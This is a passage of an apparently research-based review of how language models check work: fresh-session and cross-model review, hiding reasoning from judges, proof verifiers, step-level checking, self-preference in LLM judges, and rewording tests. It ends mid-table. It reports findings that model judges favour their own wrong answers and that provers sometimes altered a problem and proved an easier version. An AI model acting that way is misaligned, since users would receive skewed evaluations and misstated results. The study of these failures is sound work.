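A model can also miss an error because the correct version is very familiar. This is hard to study in ordinary text, since a model may have been trained on many similar sentences and researchers seldom know what it would predict. It is easier with pictures, because almost everyone, and every widely used image model, can identify the number of legs a dog normally has. Researchers can add a fifth leg to a picture of a dog and ask the model how many legs there are.

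*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) gave that test to five models that accept images and text. They had to count the legs on three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and got 2.12% right on average. Four of the five never counted the birds' legs correctly. The models did slightly better on mammals, perhaps because birds' legs are thinner and harder to see.

*CounterCount* (2026) compared pairs of synthetic images that differed only in the number of some feature. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people did almost perfectly. Most wrong answers gave the usual number for the subject. When the researchers redirected the models' attention to the relevant parts of the image, the answers moved towards the true count, so at least some of the errors came from underusing visual evidence the models had already taken in.

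People similarly overlook a repeated "the" when they read. A high score on normal images is therefore weak evidence that a model looked closely, just as finding no errors on an error-free page is weak evidence of careful proofreading.

The models in *CounterCount* relied more on the image when the visual context was broken up, when they were warned that the count might be unusual, and when they were allowed to reason. Breaking up the context defamiliarizes the image, since it makes the subject harder to recognize but keeps the feature to be counted. A warning instead tells the model what sort of error to expect. It could also make a model report five legs on a normal dog, and a test that used only altered images wouldn't reveal that mistake.

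Reasoning helps with counting, in contrast to Khullar's result for self-rating. One possible reason is that counting gives the model a definite task, such as listing the legs one by one, whereas a model asked to rate a patch may produce more arguments in its favour. No experiment has compared the two directly.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested whether models do better when shown the normal picture beside the altered one. The two images had neutral labels, so the models did not know which was the original. Many models improved, but some of the expected answers persisted. The comparison makes the change easier to notice, but the model also has to keep track of two images and work out which differences matter.

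## Do models catch more when they review without the original context?

Reviewing work in a fresh context has at most a small proven benefit. In the most direct experiment, a model reviewing in a new session scored about the same as one reviewing once in the original conversation. Hiding a model's reasoning makes weak reviewers less easily misled, but withholding the user's request gives mixed results. Checking one step at a time helps models find faulty steps, but it can miss errors that span several parts of a text.

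Someone who starts a new session may remove several things at once.

| What the reviewer doesn't see | Why this might help | What becomes hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Less risk of self-attribution bias, because nothing implies that the reviewer produced the work | Instructions the user gave along the way |
| The model's reasoning | A fluent argument can't make a wrong answer look right | Where the reasoning went wrong |
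| The original request | The reviewer has to judge the work itself | Whether the work does what the user asked |
| The rest of the document | Less irrelevant text | Contradictions and omissions |

### One review in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song Tae-Eun had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The model then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every item three times in each of four ways.

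| Review | What the model could see | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The item | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The request and the item | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

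The first review in the same session found slightly more of the planted errors than the fresh-session review. The fresh-session review had a higher F1 score because it produced fewer false alarms, 3.1 per item against 4.2. Some of these false alarms may have been genuine mistakes in the model's original work, because the scoring recognized only planted errors.

The fresh session differs statistically significantly only from the second same-session review (p = .004). Its difference from the first same-session review is not significant (p = .26), and the p-value for its difference from the fresh session that included the request is just above the usual threshold (p = .057).

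The first version of Song's paper claimed much more, reporting that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in every run. But Song had tested only the first run for significance. The F1 scores for each run show why testing only one mattered.

| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, first review | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded (19.4%) |
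| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The fresh session came first only in run 1. Song excluded one run because 92% of its descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so the model may not have found those errors itself. With that run included, all three differences would be significant. The records of the other runs are also weak, because they contain only what a Claude session transcribed into files and no raw output. Song calls them unverified rather than clean.

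The scoring adds more uncertainty. A program matched each reported problem to a planted error by location and keywords, but pointing to the right line was enough to count as a match, even if the reviewer described a different problem. The keywords were Korean, but many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, so the program may have given them too little credit. On the other hand, the model may review better in English, which would have raised their scores. Song can't tell which effect was larger.

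Even the significant difference is hard to interpret. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the prompt specified for the second same-session review told the model to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. A model that follows this instruction will tend to leave out errors it has already found, so its second review will score badly when counted alone. It is fairer to count the errors found by the two same-session reviews combined, which came to 53 of 150 (35%) in the first run. Pairs of fresh-session reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%, depending on the runs. Song's comparisons of pairs do not cover whether a user who has already done one review in the original session should do the next one there or in a new session.

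The design may also understate the benefit of reviewing in a new session. Song planted the errors after the model had written the items, so the same-session reviewer was looking for mistakes it had not made. Self-attribution bias is strongest when a model judges work it has just produced.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports another test of a separate session. Eight models checked outputs that misleading material in the context might have contaminated. A separate call to the same model reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. The separate call left contamination at 15% to 50%, while validation from outside the model left it at 10% or less in seven of the eight cases. The figures for individual models are rough because each had only 20 trials. The reductions are also measured against no check at all, so they don't show how much better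 a separate call is than a check in the original session.

### A reviewer from another developer

A fresh session removes the conversation, but the reviewer still has the same training. In a follow-up to that experiment, Song added three reviewers from other developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reviewed the same 30 items, sometimes with the original request and sometimes without it.

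A different developer's model is not necessarily a better reviewer. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3%, but this was not significantly above the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it.

The clearest result came from combining two reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both without the request, together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

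How much should a second review add? If two reviewers find errors independently, with detection rates *r* and *s*, the share that at least one of them finds is

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)

The expected detection rate for two independent reviews should be calculated from the rates of the two runs in the pair. Using Claude's average rate of 27.1% instead gives 1 − 0.729², or about 47%, which makes the observed 42.7% look as if the two sessions were almost independent. But the average covers three runs, and the 42.7% comes from one pair. The three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors (37.3%, 24.7% and 19.3%). Any pair that includes the best run must find at least 37.3%, so the lowest pair, at 30.0%, must be the two weaker runs, and the 42.7% pair must include the best one.

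| Pair of reviews | Expected if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's two weaker runs | 39% | 30.0% |
| Claude's best run and one of the others | 49% or 53% | 42.7% |
| Claude's best run and GPT-5.4's first run | 64% | 56.7% |

Every pair found at least six points less than independent reviewers would have. Some of this shortfall would be expected if some errors are easy for any reviewer and others are hard for all of them. Models may also share errors because of similar training, even when they come from different developers.

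Most of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews could come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer, rather than from using two different models. In the table, GPT-5.4's first run alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 items where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, which is not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may also have had an unfair advantage, since it ran in a coding tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its findings mentions the answer files, but it could still have read them.

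Song also reanalysed public data from ReaLMistake, a collection of mistakes in language models' responses. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by a different model raised detection by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This result doesn't settle the question either, because the data came from older models and the reviewers only had to say whether a response contained a mistake.

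The two kinds of reviewer seem to suit different work. On code, Claude in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%. Song did not test these differences for significance. The outside models also raised a distinctive kind of false alarm, reporting that a feature or tool from Claude's developer did not exist. Song's keyword search found 136 of these among 1,995 false alarms.

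Adding more reviewers soon helps very little. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%. Running the code or checking the facts against a source might help more than a third review.

### Withholding the request

A reviewer who knows what the user asked for may check the work only against that request and overlook other problems. Song tested this by giving the outside models the work with or without the original request. In the fifth column, Song counted sessions that crashed or produced unreadable output as reviews that found nothing.

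| Reviewer | F1 with request | F1 without request | Change | Change if failed sessions count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |

Song did not test these changes for significance, and most are smaller than the variation between Claude's runs. Claude also scored higher in a fresh session without the request (28.6%) than with it (23.8%), but in that comparison the reviewer with the request also worked as a subagent, a helper that another session calls.

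The average may combine opposite effects on different kinds of work. Without the request, GPT-5.4's F1 on code fell from 37.2% to 29.8%, while its F1 on presentation scripts rose from 15.4% to 25.8%. One plausible reason is that a program has to meet requirements that the code itself doesn't state. If a user asks for a calculator that skips public holidays and the program skips only weekends, the code may run without errors, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the request can't know that anything is missing. A presentation script has fewer such requirements, and a reviewer can often judge whether its facts are right without knowing what the user wanted.

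### Hiding the reasoning

A reviewer could use a reasoning model's intermediate thoughts to find where an answer went wrong, or be persuaded by them to accept a bad answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten models to judge answers with and without the reasoning that led to them.

In one test, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The table shows how four of the judges assessed those answers, with error rates recalculated as shares of the wrong and the correct answers.

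| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without → with reasoning | All judgements that were right, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 58% → 33% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 74% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 63% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 76% → 84% |

Reading the reasoning made the weakest judge accept far too many answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate overall, but mainly because most of the answers were wrong. It also rejected 44% of the correct answers after reading the reasoning, which would be a serious problem if most of the work were sound. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, none of the three stronger judges became more accurate with the reasoning. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers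 and reasoning, every judge accepted more of the answers after reading the reasoning.

The judges seem to have reacted partly to style. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the facts came at the beginning, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. Readers have good reason to distrust rambling reasoning, but these facts had no bearing on whether the answers were right.

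This research also helps to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the conversation. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them. When it judged them in a new session, it accepted 61.7% if it could read the same reasoning and 53.7% if it couldn't. Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern, so for these two models a new session made little difference when the reasoning was included. But the larger Qwen3-32B accepted slightly more answers when it couldn't see the reasoning.

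Stricter judges weren't always more accurate. Qwen3-8B was right about 63% of the time in all three conditions, so hiding the reasoning only replaced some mistaken acceptances with mistaken rejections. Tu and colleagues also told the judges to give a verdict without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway than a model that works through the question.

### Separate verifiers in mathematics

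Several recent systems for mathematical research use one component to write proofs and another to check them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia, in which a generator, a verifier and a reviser work in a loop until the verifier approves a proof or the system reaches a limit on attempts. All three use the same underlying Gemini model.

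The developers say they chose this design because a model recognized flaws it had missed while writing once they separated its final answer from its intermediate reasoning and added suitable prompts. Feng and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long chain of reasoning may act as misleading support for a wrong answer. The second explanation would fit what Tu and colleagues found with weak judges.

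To see what the whole Aletheia system added, the researchers compared it with Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system built on the same model. Deep Think solved 8 of 13 problems posed by Paul Erdős that Aletheia had solved, while using about twice as much computing per problem. But this comparison favours Aletheia, because the researchers chose the problems from its successes. Deep Think might have solved some problems that Aletheia failed.

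Results on a fixed set of 30 Olympiad-level problems are better evidence. Aletheia scored 93% without tools and beat Deep Think at every compute level tested. But Aletheia also revises its proofs and can decline to answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of hiding the reasoning from the verifier. That would require running Aletheia twice, changing only whether the verifier could see the reasoning.

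The verifier also approved many bad proofs. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and it returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these and found that 137, or 68.5%, were fundamentally flawed. A newer model did much better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems. In each of two runs, Aletheia offered six solutions, and experts judged four correct in one run and five in the other. Google DeepMind (2026) emphasizes that the system can report that it failed, which saves researchers from reading a bad proof of every problem it can't solve.

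*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system with a similar division of labour. When one session both writes and checks a proof, the strategy stays in context and biases the model towards accepting it, which the researchers call "context contamination". QED's verifier sees only the problem and the finished proof. The researchers first tried using one model for both jobs in separate sessions, but it still missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. They give no figures for those attempts.

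Their later results suggest that one model can do both jobs. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the system accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. GPT-5.5 may be a better checker than the models in the early attempts, and QED's checks had also become much stricter. Before it examines the steps of a proof, QED checks that the proof answers the exact question and that each cited theorem exists in the stated source.

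Seventeen correct acceptances are encouraging but not conclusive, because 17 in a row would still occur about 5% of the time if 16% of accepted proofs were wrong. An and colleagues do not say how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound, so the verifier's record may partly reflect rejecting sound proofs. On two problems they removed parts of the system to see what went wrong, but they did not test a verifier that could see the prover's context.

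*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) adds a computer check to review by a model. One part of an agent called Rethlas writes an ordinary proof, and another part looks for errors in it. A second agent then translates the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean check doesn't depend on how a model reads the proof, but someone still has to make sure that the Lean version states the right theorem.

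### Checking one piece at a time

A reviewer can also work without most of the document. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early method of this kind. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its facts, answers each question, and revises the draft. In the "factored" version, the model can't see the draft while answering, so it can't just copy what it wrote.

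Suppose a model lists politicians born in New York and includes someone born in Boston. Asked separately where that person was born, it may well answer Boston. The researchers found that models were usually more accurate when answering such questions than when stating the same facts in a long draft, so some of the original mistakes did not come from missing knowledge. But if the model's own information about the birthplace is wrong, it will confirm the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes this limitation in specialized fields such as engineering, where the model's knowledge may be incomplete or out of date.

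Reasoning is harder to divide up, because a step may depend on earlier ones. Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models write each step together with the minimal set of premises it relied on. The checker was then given only that step and those premises, which kept out irrelevant text but preserved the support for the step. Suppose a proof covers positive and negative numbers but forgets zero. Its last line, "so the result holds for all numbers", looks fine by itself, but reading it beside its two premises makes it clear that they don't cover zero.

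Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, made the method work on ordinary solutions that don't list their premises. A model first identifies the earlier steps that each step needs. These premises should be enough to check the step, and removing any one of them should make the check impossible. The model then checks the step alone for calculation mistakes, and with its premises for logical mistakes. Finally, the procedure marks any valid step that depends on a faulty one as an "accumulation error".

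The researchers tested this on solutions to school maths problems in which a small model had reached the wrong answer. The table shows how often two larger models classified each type of step correctly.

| Type of step | GPT-4o, all earlier steps → premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps → premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% → 94% | 97% → 89% |
| Wrong in itself | 48% → 55% | 61% → 75% |
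| Valid but based on an earlier error | 13% → 45% | 12% → 58% |

The largest gains are in the last row, but they are partly automatic. Once the model marks step 3 as wrong, the procedure also marks the valid steps that depend on it, without the model rereading them. The middle row is more relevant for finding the original mistake, and it shows improvements of 7 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama.

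The method can also make models reject good work. On correct solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B classified 96% of steps correctly when it saw everything before them, but only 78% when it saw just the premises. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91% to 51%, and its overall accuracy on the competition problems dropped. A valid step looks unjustified if the model leaves out a premise that the step needs. GPT-4o missed 6% of the premises in school problems and 10% in competition problems.

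These figures rely on labels from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers checked a sample of 71 by hand and disagreed with o1-preview's error labels in five cases. They also found that models were better at spotting planted errors than errors in solutions that had really gone wrong, as in the experiments on self-correction.

*VeryTrace* (2026) extends the idea by giving each step a type, such as calculation, assumption or deduction. A program recalculates the arithmetic, so the model doesn't have to judge it. Deductions must still be checked to see whether the conclusion follows from the listed premises.

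### Errors that no single piece contains

Fact-checkers often use a similar method on long articles, splitting the text into short claims and comparing each with a source. This can miss errors in how the claims fit together. Suppose a newspaper reports that a mayor resigned in May to care for a relative and that an audit in June found money missing from the city's accounts. A model summarizes the report as follows:

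"An audit found money missing from the city's accounts. The mayor then resigned."

A summary might say that an audit found money missing and the mayor then resigned, when in fact the mayor resigned first. This reverses the order and implies that the mayor resigned because of the audit. A checker that splits the sentence into "an audit found money missing" and "the mayor resigned" will confirm both claims and miss the error, because splitting them drops the word "then". Keeping the word doesn't help much if the checker sees only "the mayor then resigned", because it can't tell what the resignation is supposed to have followed.

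*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test made entirely of texts that mislead even though each claim in them is true. A model wrote these texts by rearranging claims from recaps of television episodes and summaries of books. A method that checks only whether each claim is true should accept them.

One remedy is to compare claims with each other as well as with the source. This quickly becomes too much work, since a report with 100 claims has 4,950 pairs, and some contradictions involve three or more claims. It takes less work to extract each claim with its dates, causes and conditions, then read the whole text once for its order and structure. In the mayor example, "resigned in May" and "audit in June" would be enough to expose the mistake.

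### What context a reviewer needs

Reviewers can also fail because they have too little information. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a proof checker on a valid proof by Aletheia from FirstProof. The checker failed to validate it in three runs because the proof relied on conventions that mathematicians in the field take for granted. The researchers then supplied a missing assumption and a sketch of the reference solution. The checker still raised two possible flaws. It raised one because it found a source online with a series written differently, but it correctly dismissed that objection.

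Adding a solution sketch also gives the reviewer the expected answer, which forensic laboratories try to delay. The assumption alone might have been enough, with less risk of bias. A good review package for a proof would therefore include definitions, conventions and any results the proof relies on, but not the author's explanation of why it works.

The reviewer also needs the original request at some point. An and colleagues found that models sometimes changed the problem slightly, for example by adding an assumption, and then gave a valid proof of the easier version. QED therefore compares the original problem word by word with what the proof establishes. But a verifier that has the request can still misunderstand it. Of the 63 technically correct solutions that Aletheia found in the Erdős study, 50 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask.

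*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a small trial in which one model session did the work, a second verified it and a third made the final decision. The later sessions could see the earlier conclusions and confirmed them every time. A new session can't give an independent opinion if the user pastes in the previous reviewer's approval along with the work.

A user could combine these lessons by following the order of sequential unmasking. A fresh session would first review the work with only the definitions and sources it needs, and record its findings. It would then receive the original request and check whether the work met it. This would take one extra message and would let the reviewer notice both a wrong calculation and a forgotten requirement. Song tested reviewers with and without the request, but not reviewers that received it halfway through.

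## Does rewording or translating the work expose its errors?

Changing a couple of words in a model's wrong answer can make the model slightly less likely to favour it, but rewording the answer more fully can have the opposite effect. Translating the work into a form that a computer can run or check is a much stronger test. All of these methods depend on the new version making the same claim as the old one.

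### What can happen to an error in a rewording

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The risk rose from 2% to 3%, a 33% increase." The risk rose by one percentage point, which is half of the original 2%, so the increase is 50%. The author probably divided by the new risk instead of the old one. Here are three ways someone might reword the sentence:

| Rewording | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
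| "The risk went up by a third, from 2% to 3%." | It survives |
| "The risk went up by half, from 2% to 3%." | The rewording silently repairs it |
| "The risk went up by 33 percentage points, from 2% to 3%." | A new error takes its place |

Only the first version gives a checker a fair chance of finding the original mistake. It may even make the mistake easier to see, since a third of 2 is obviously less than 1. The second version would pass a careful check even though the draft was still wrong. The third would make the checker search the draft for a confusion between percentages and percentage points that isn't there.

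A rewording can also keep a false claim but leave out the evidence against it. "The risk went up by a third" accurately restates the author's claim, but without the two figures nobody can tell it is wrong.

If a rewording silently corrects an error, the checker will miss the error only if they read the new version alone. Someone who compares the two versions will see "half" in one and "33%" in the other, and will have to work out which is right. Used this way, a rewording is closer to a second opinion than to defamiliarization, because whoever did the rewording has in effect redone the calculation.

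### Replacing two words

Developers often use a model to choose the better of two answers, for instance when comparing or training models. If the model wrote one of the answers itself, it may favour that one, a tendency called self-preference. It may recognize its own answer from the wording, even without a label.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising that wording would help. Models read passages of about 4,200 words and answered multiple-choice questions, giving a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, with the passage available. Mahbub and Feng focused on what they call harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right.

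DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the five main judges, judged itself the winner against the other models 73% of the time, but it had actually won 66% of the time. The three larger judges were more accurate overall than the two smaller ones, but their accuracy fell further in the harmful cases.

The researchers also asked the judges, in a separate conversation, which of the two answers was their own. In the harmful cases, recognizing an answer and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because a model asked which answer it wrote may pick the one it agrees with, which it would also pick if asked which was better.

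Changing the wording is a better test. Mahbub and Feng used a model that was not one of the judges to replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. The option stayed the same, so the error remained. All five main judges then chose the correct answer more often in the harmful cases. The table gives figures for four other judges. Its last column covers all comparisons, not just the harmful ones.

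| Judge | Chose the correct answer over its own wrong one, before → after | Identified its own answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

These gains are modest, though the change takes very little effort. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The results also don't fit the recognition theory neatly, because Mistral gained the most although it had hardly ever identified its own answers.

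A judge that rejected its own answers more often would also do better in the harmful cases, so the cases where its answer was right matter too. When Mahbub and Feng included those, six of nine judges became more accurate and three became less accurate. The changes ranged from a gain of 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B to a loss of 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, and averaged less than one point. DeepSeek-V3 improved in the harmful cases, so it must have lost more by rejecting its own correct answers.

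Clumsy synonyms could have produced the same results by making the answers worse, so 30 people compared 500 answers before and after the rewording, without knowing which was which. They found no difference in quality. The rewording also had less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

A similar experiment with code gave similar results. An outside model rewrote two judges' faulty programs in a different style, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that gave the same output as the originals in every test. This checks fidelity much more firmly than asking people whether two explanations seem equally good. The judges' accuracy rose against some competitors and stayed the same against the rest. Some of the groups must have been tiny, though, because one judge went from 66.67% to 83.33%, which is what four and then five correct choices out of six would give.

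### When the judge rewords the other answer

When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge, the judges identified their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng had expected that removing every difference in style would help more than using two synonyms, which helped a little.

Mahbub and Feng explain this by what they call shared belief. A judge can favour an answer because it sounds familiar or because the judge agrees with it. Once both answers sound the same, only agreement remains as a reason, and in the harmful cases the judge agrees with the wrong answer.

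This explains why some self-preference would remain, but doesn't by itself explain why it would grow. If style and belief both favoured the judge's own answer, removing style should have weakened the preference. The preference could still grow if style had been distracting the judge from the content. Suppose a judge decides half of the harmful cases by style, choosing its own answer in 60% of them, and half by belief, choosing its own answer in 80%. Overall, it chooses its own answer in 70% of cases. If the styles match and it decides every case by belief, that rises to 80%.

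The judge may instead have paraphrased badly, because it had got the question wrong and had to restate an argument for an answer other than its own. The quality checks that Mahbub and Feng describe were mainly for the synonyms, so they don't rule this out. An experimenter could test it by having a neutral model paraphrase both answers and asking people whether the correct one had become less convincing.

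Mahbub and Feng also put style and belief in conflict by having each model write the argument for the other model's option. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the argument for it. This fits a preference for their own style, but stronger models may also just write better arguments.

A model that has made a mistake is a poor choice to reword the competing answer. Someone comparing two answers would do better to have a third model reword both, and to check that each reworded version still reaches its original conclusion.

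### Self-preference or uncertainty?

The harmful cases are all questions that the judge got wrong, so they are probably hard for it. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes choose its own by chance, and an experimenter who looks only at these cases will count every such choice as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. They kept the question and the better answer, but replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The judge is still facing a question it failed, but neither answer is its own. Self-preference is then whatever is left after a subtraction:

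Self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

For example, if a judge chooses its own wrong answers 35% of the time and other models' wrong answers 30% of the time, only 5 percentage points are due to the answers being its own.

The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies covering more than 37,000 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The effect varied widely between models. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

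One of the four studies was Mahbub and Feng's. The table shows results for the three judges that Roytburg and colleagues retested on that study's reading questions. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer | Chose another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
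| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |

The two small models judged their own wrong answers more harshly than those of other models. This agrees with Mahbub and Feng, who found that weaker models often preferred other models' reasoning even when their own answer was right. Only Llama-4-Scout showed self-preference, by 5.8 to 8.0 points against each of its four competitors.

These results limit how much any disguise could help. If Llama-4-Scout could not recognize its own wrong answers, it would presumably still choose them about 29% of the time, as it does with other models' wrong answers. Hiding the author would therefore remove less than a fifth of its mistakes in these cases. The rest occur because the model has no answer to the question or has a wrong one.

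The control does not overturn the rewording result. The retest left out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick as judges, two of the three models in which Mahbub and Feng found the problem. Its main results also give only one figure per judge, with none for reworded answers alone. It is also unclear how uncertainty would explain the gains from synonyms. If the new words had only made the judges more erratic, their accuracy would have moved towards 50%. Three of the four further judges fit that pattern, but GLM-4.5-Air was already above 50% and improved.

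Mahbub and Feng's control doesn't settle the question either. Judges reacted less to the synonyms when comparing two other models' answers, but this may be because those judges had often answered the question correctly themselves and so knew the answer. A better experiment would combine the two designs by replacing words in the judge's wrong answer and in another model's wrong answer to the same question, then comparing how much the judge's assessment changes each time.

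Some models favour other models' answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of answers that two outside models had scored as about equally good. They compared how often each model chose its own answer with a baseline, which was how often it chose a comparable answer from another model. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 31 points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 23 points less often. Disguising the author might therefore make some models more lenient towards their own work. Most of the tasks were open-ended, such as writing and giving information, so the results may not apply to questions with one correct answer.

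### Asking the question in another way

A user can also reword the question instead of the answer. If a model gives different answers to two versions of the same question, at least one is wrong.

Suppose a user asks, "If a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 20%, is the price back where it started?" The wording makes it easy to answer yes. The user then asks, "A coat costs £100. The shop takes 20% off, then adds 20% to the reduced price. What does the coat cost now?" A model that works through this version will get £80 and then £96, which exposes the error if it first answered yes. But a model that consistently treats opposite percentages as cancelling out will answer yes and then £100, so comparing the two answers won't expose the error.

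Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. When the user rewords the questions, 8 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones change. The user investigates those 12 answers and finds 8 errors, a detection rate of 40% and a precision of 67%. Of the 88 answers that stayed the same, 12 are still wrong. Their error rate is about 14%, compared with 20% at the start, so consistency justifies only slightly more confidence in an answer.

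The experiments on self-preference contain a real example. Mahbub and Feng asked for every judgement twice, reversing the order of the two answers the second time, and discarded any case in which the judge's choice changed. This is a simple consistency check, since the order should make no difference. Every harmful choice they reported had passed it, so when DeepSeek-V3 chose its own wrong answer, it did so in both orders.

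Rewording a question can also cause false alarms. "How many patients did the drug help?" and "How many patients improved while taking the drug?" look like the same question, but some patients would have improved without the drug, so a model that gives two different numbers may be right both times.

### Translating there and back

Back-translation means translating a text into another language and then having someone else translate it back without seeing the original. Differences between the original and the back-translated text show where the meaning may have changed.

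Translating a text into another language and back mainly tests the translation. For example, "The risk rose from 2% to 3%, a 33% increase" becomes "Le risque est passé de 2 % à 3 %, soit une augmentation de 33 %" in French and comes back almost word for word. The match shows that the French is accurate, but it doesn't reveal that the increase is actually 50%.

A back-translation can match the original even when the translation is wrong, because two errors can cancel out. A careless translator may turn "The patients eventually recovered" into French with "éventuellement", which means "possibly". If a second translator then turns "éventuellement" back into "eventually", the English will match the original, and only French readers will think the recovery was in doubt.

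Back-translation is more useful to an author when the original is ambiguous. Suppose a report says, "We excluded older men and women." A translator could reasonably take "older" to describe only the men and write "les femmes et les hommes âgés", which might come back as "We excluded women and older men." The author would see that the original sentence could mean the study included no women.

Programmers can make a similar round trip by having a model describe some code in plain language, then having a fresh session write a new program from the description. Suppose a shop intends to give free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its program does so only on orders above £50. There are three likely outcomes:

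| Description of the code | New program | What the programmer can learn |
|---|---|---|
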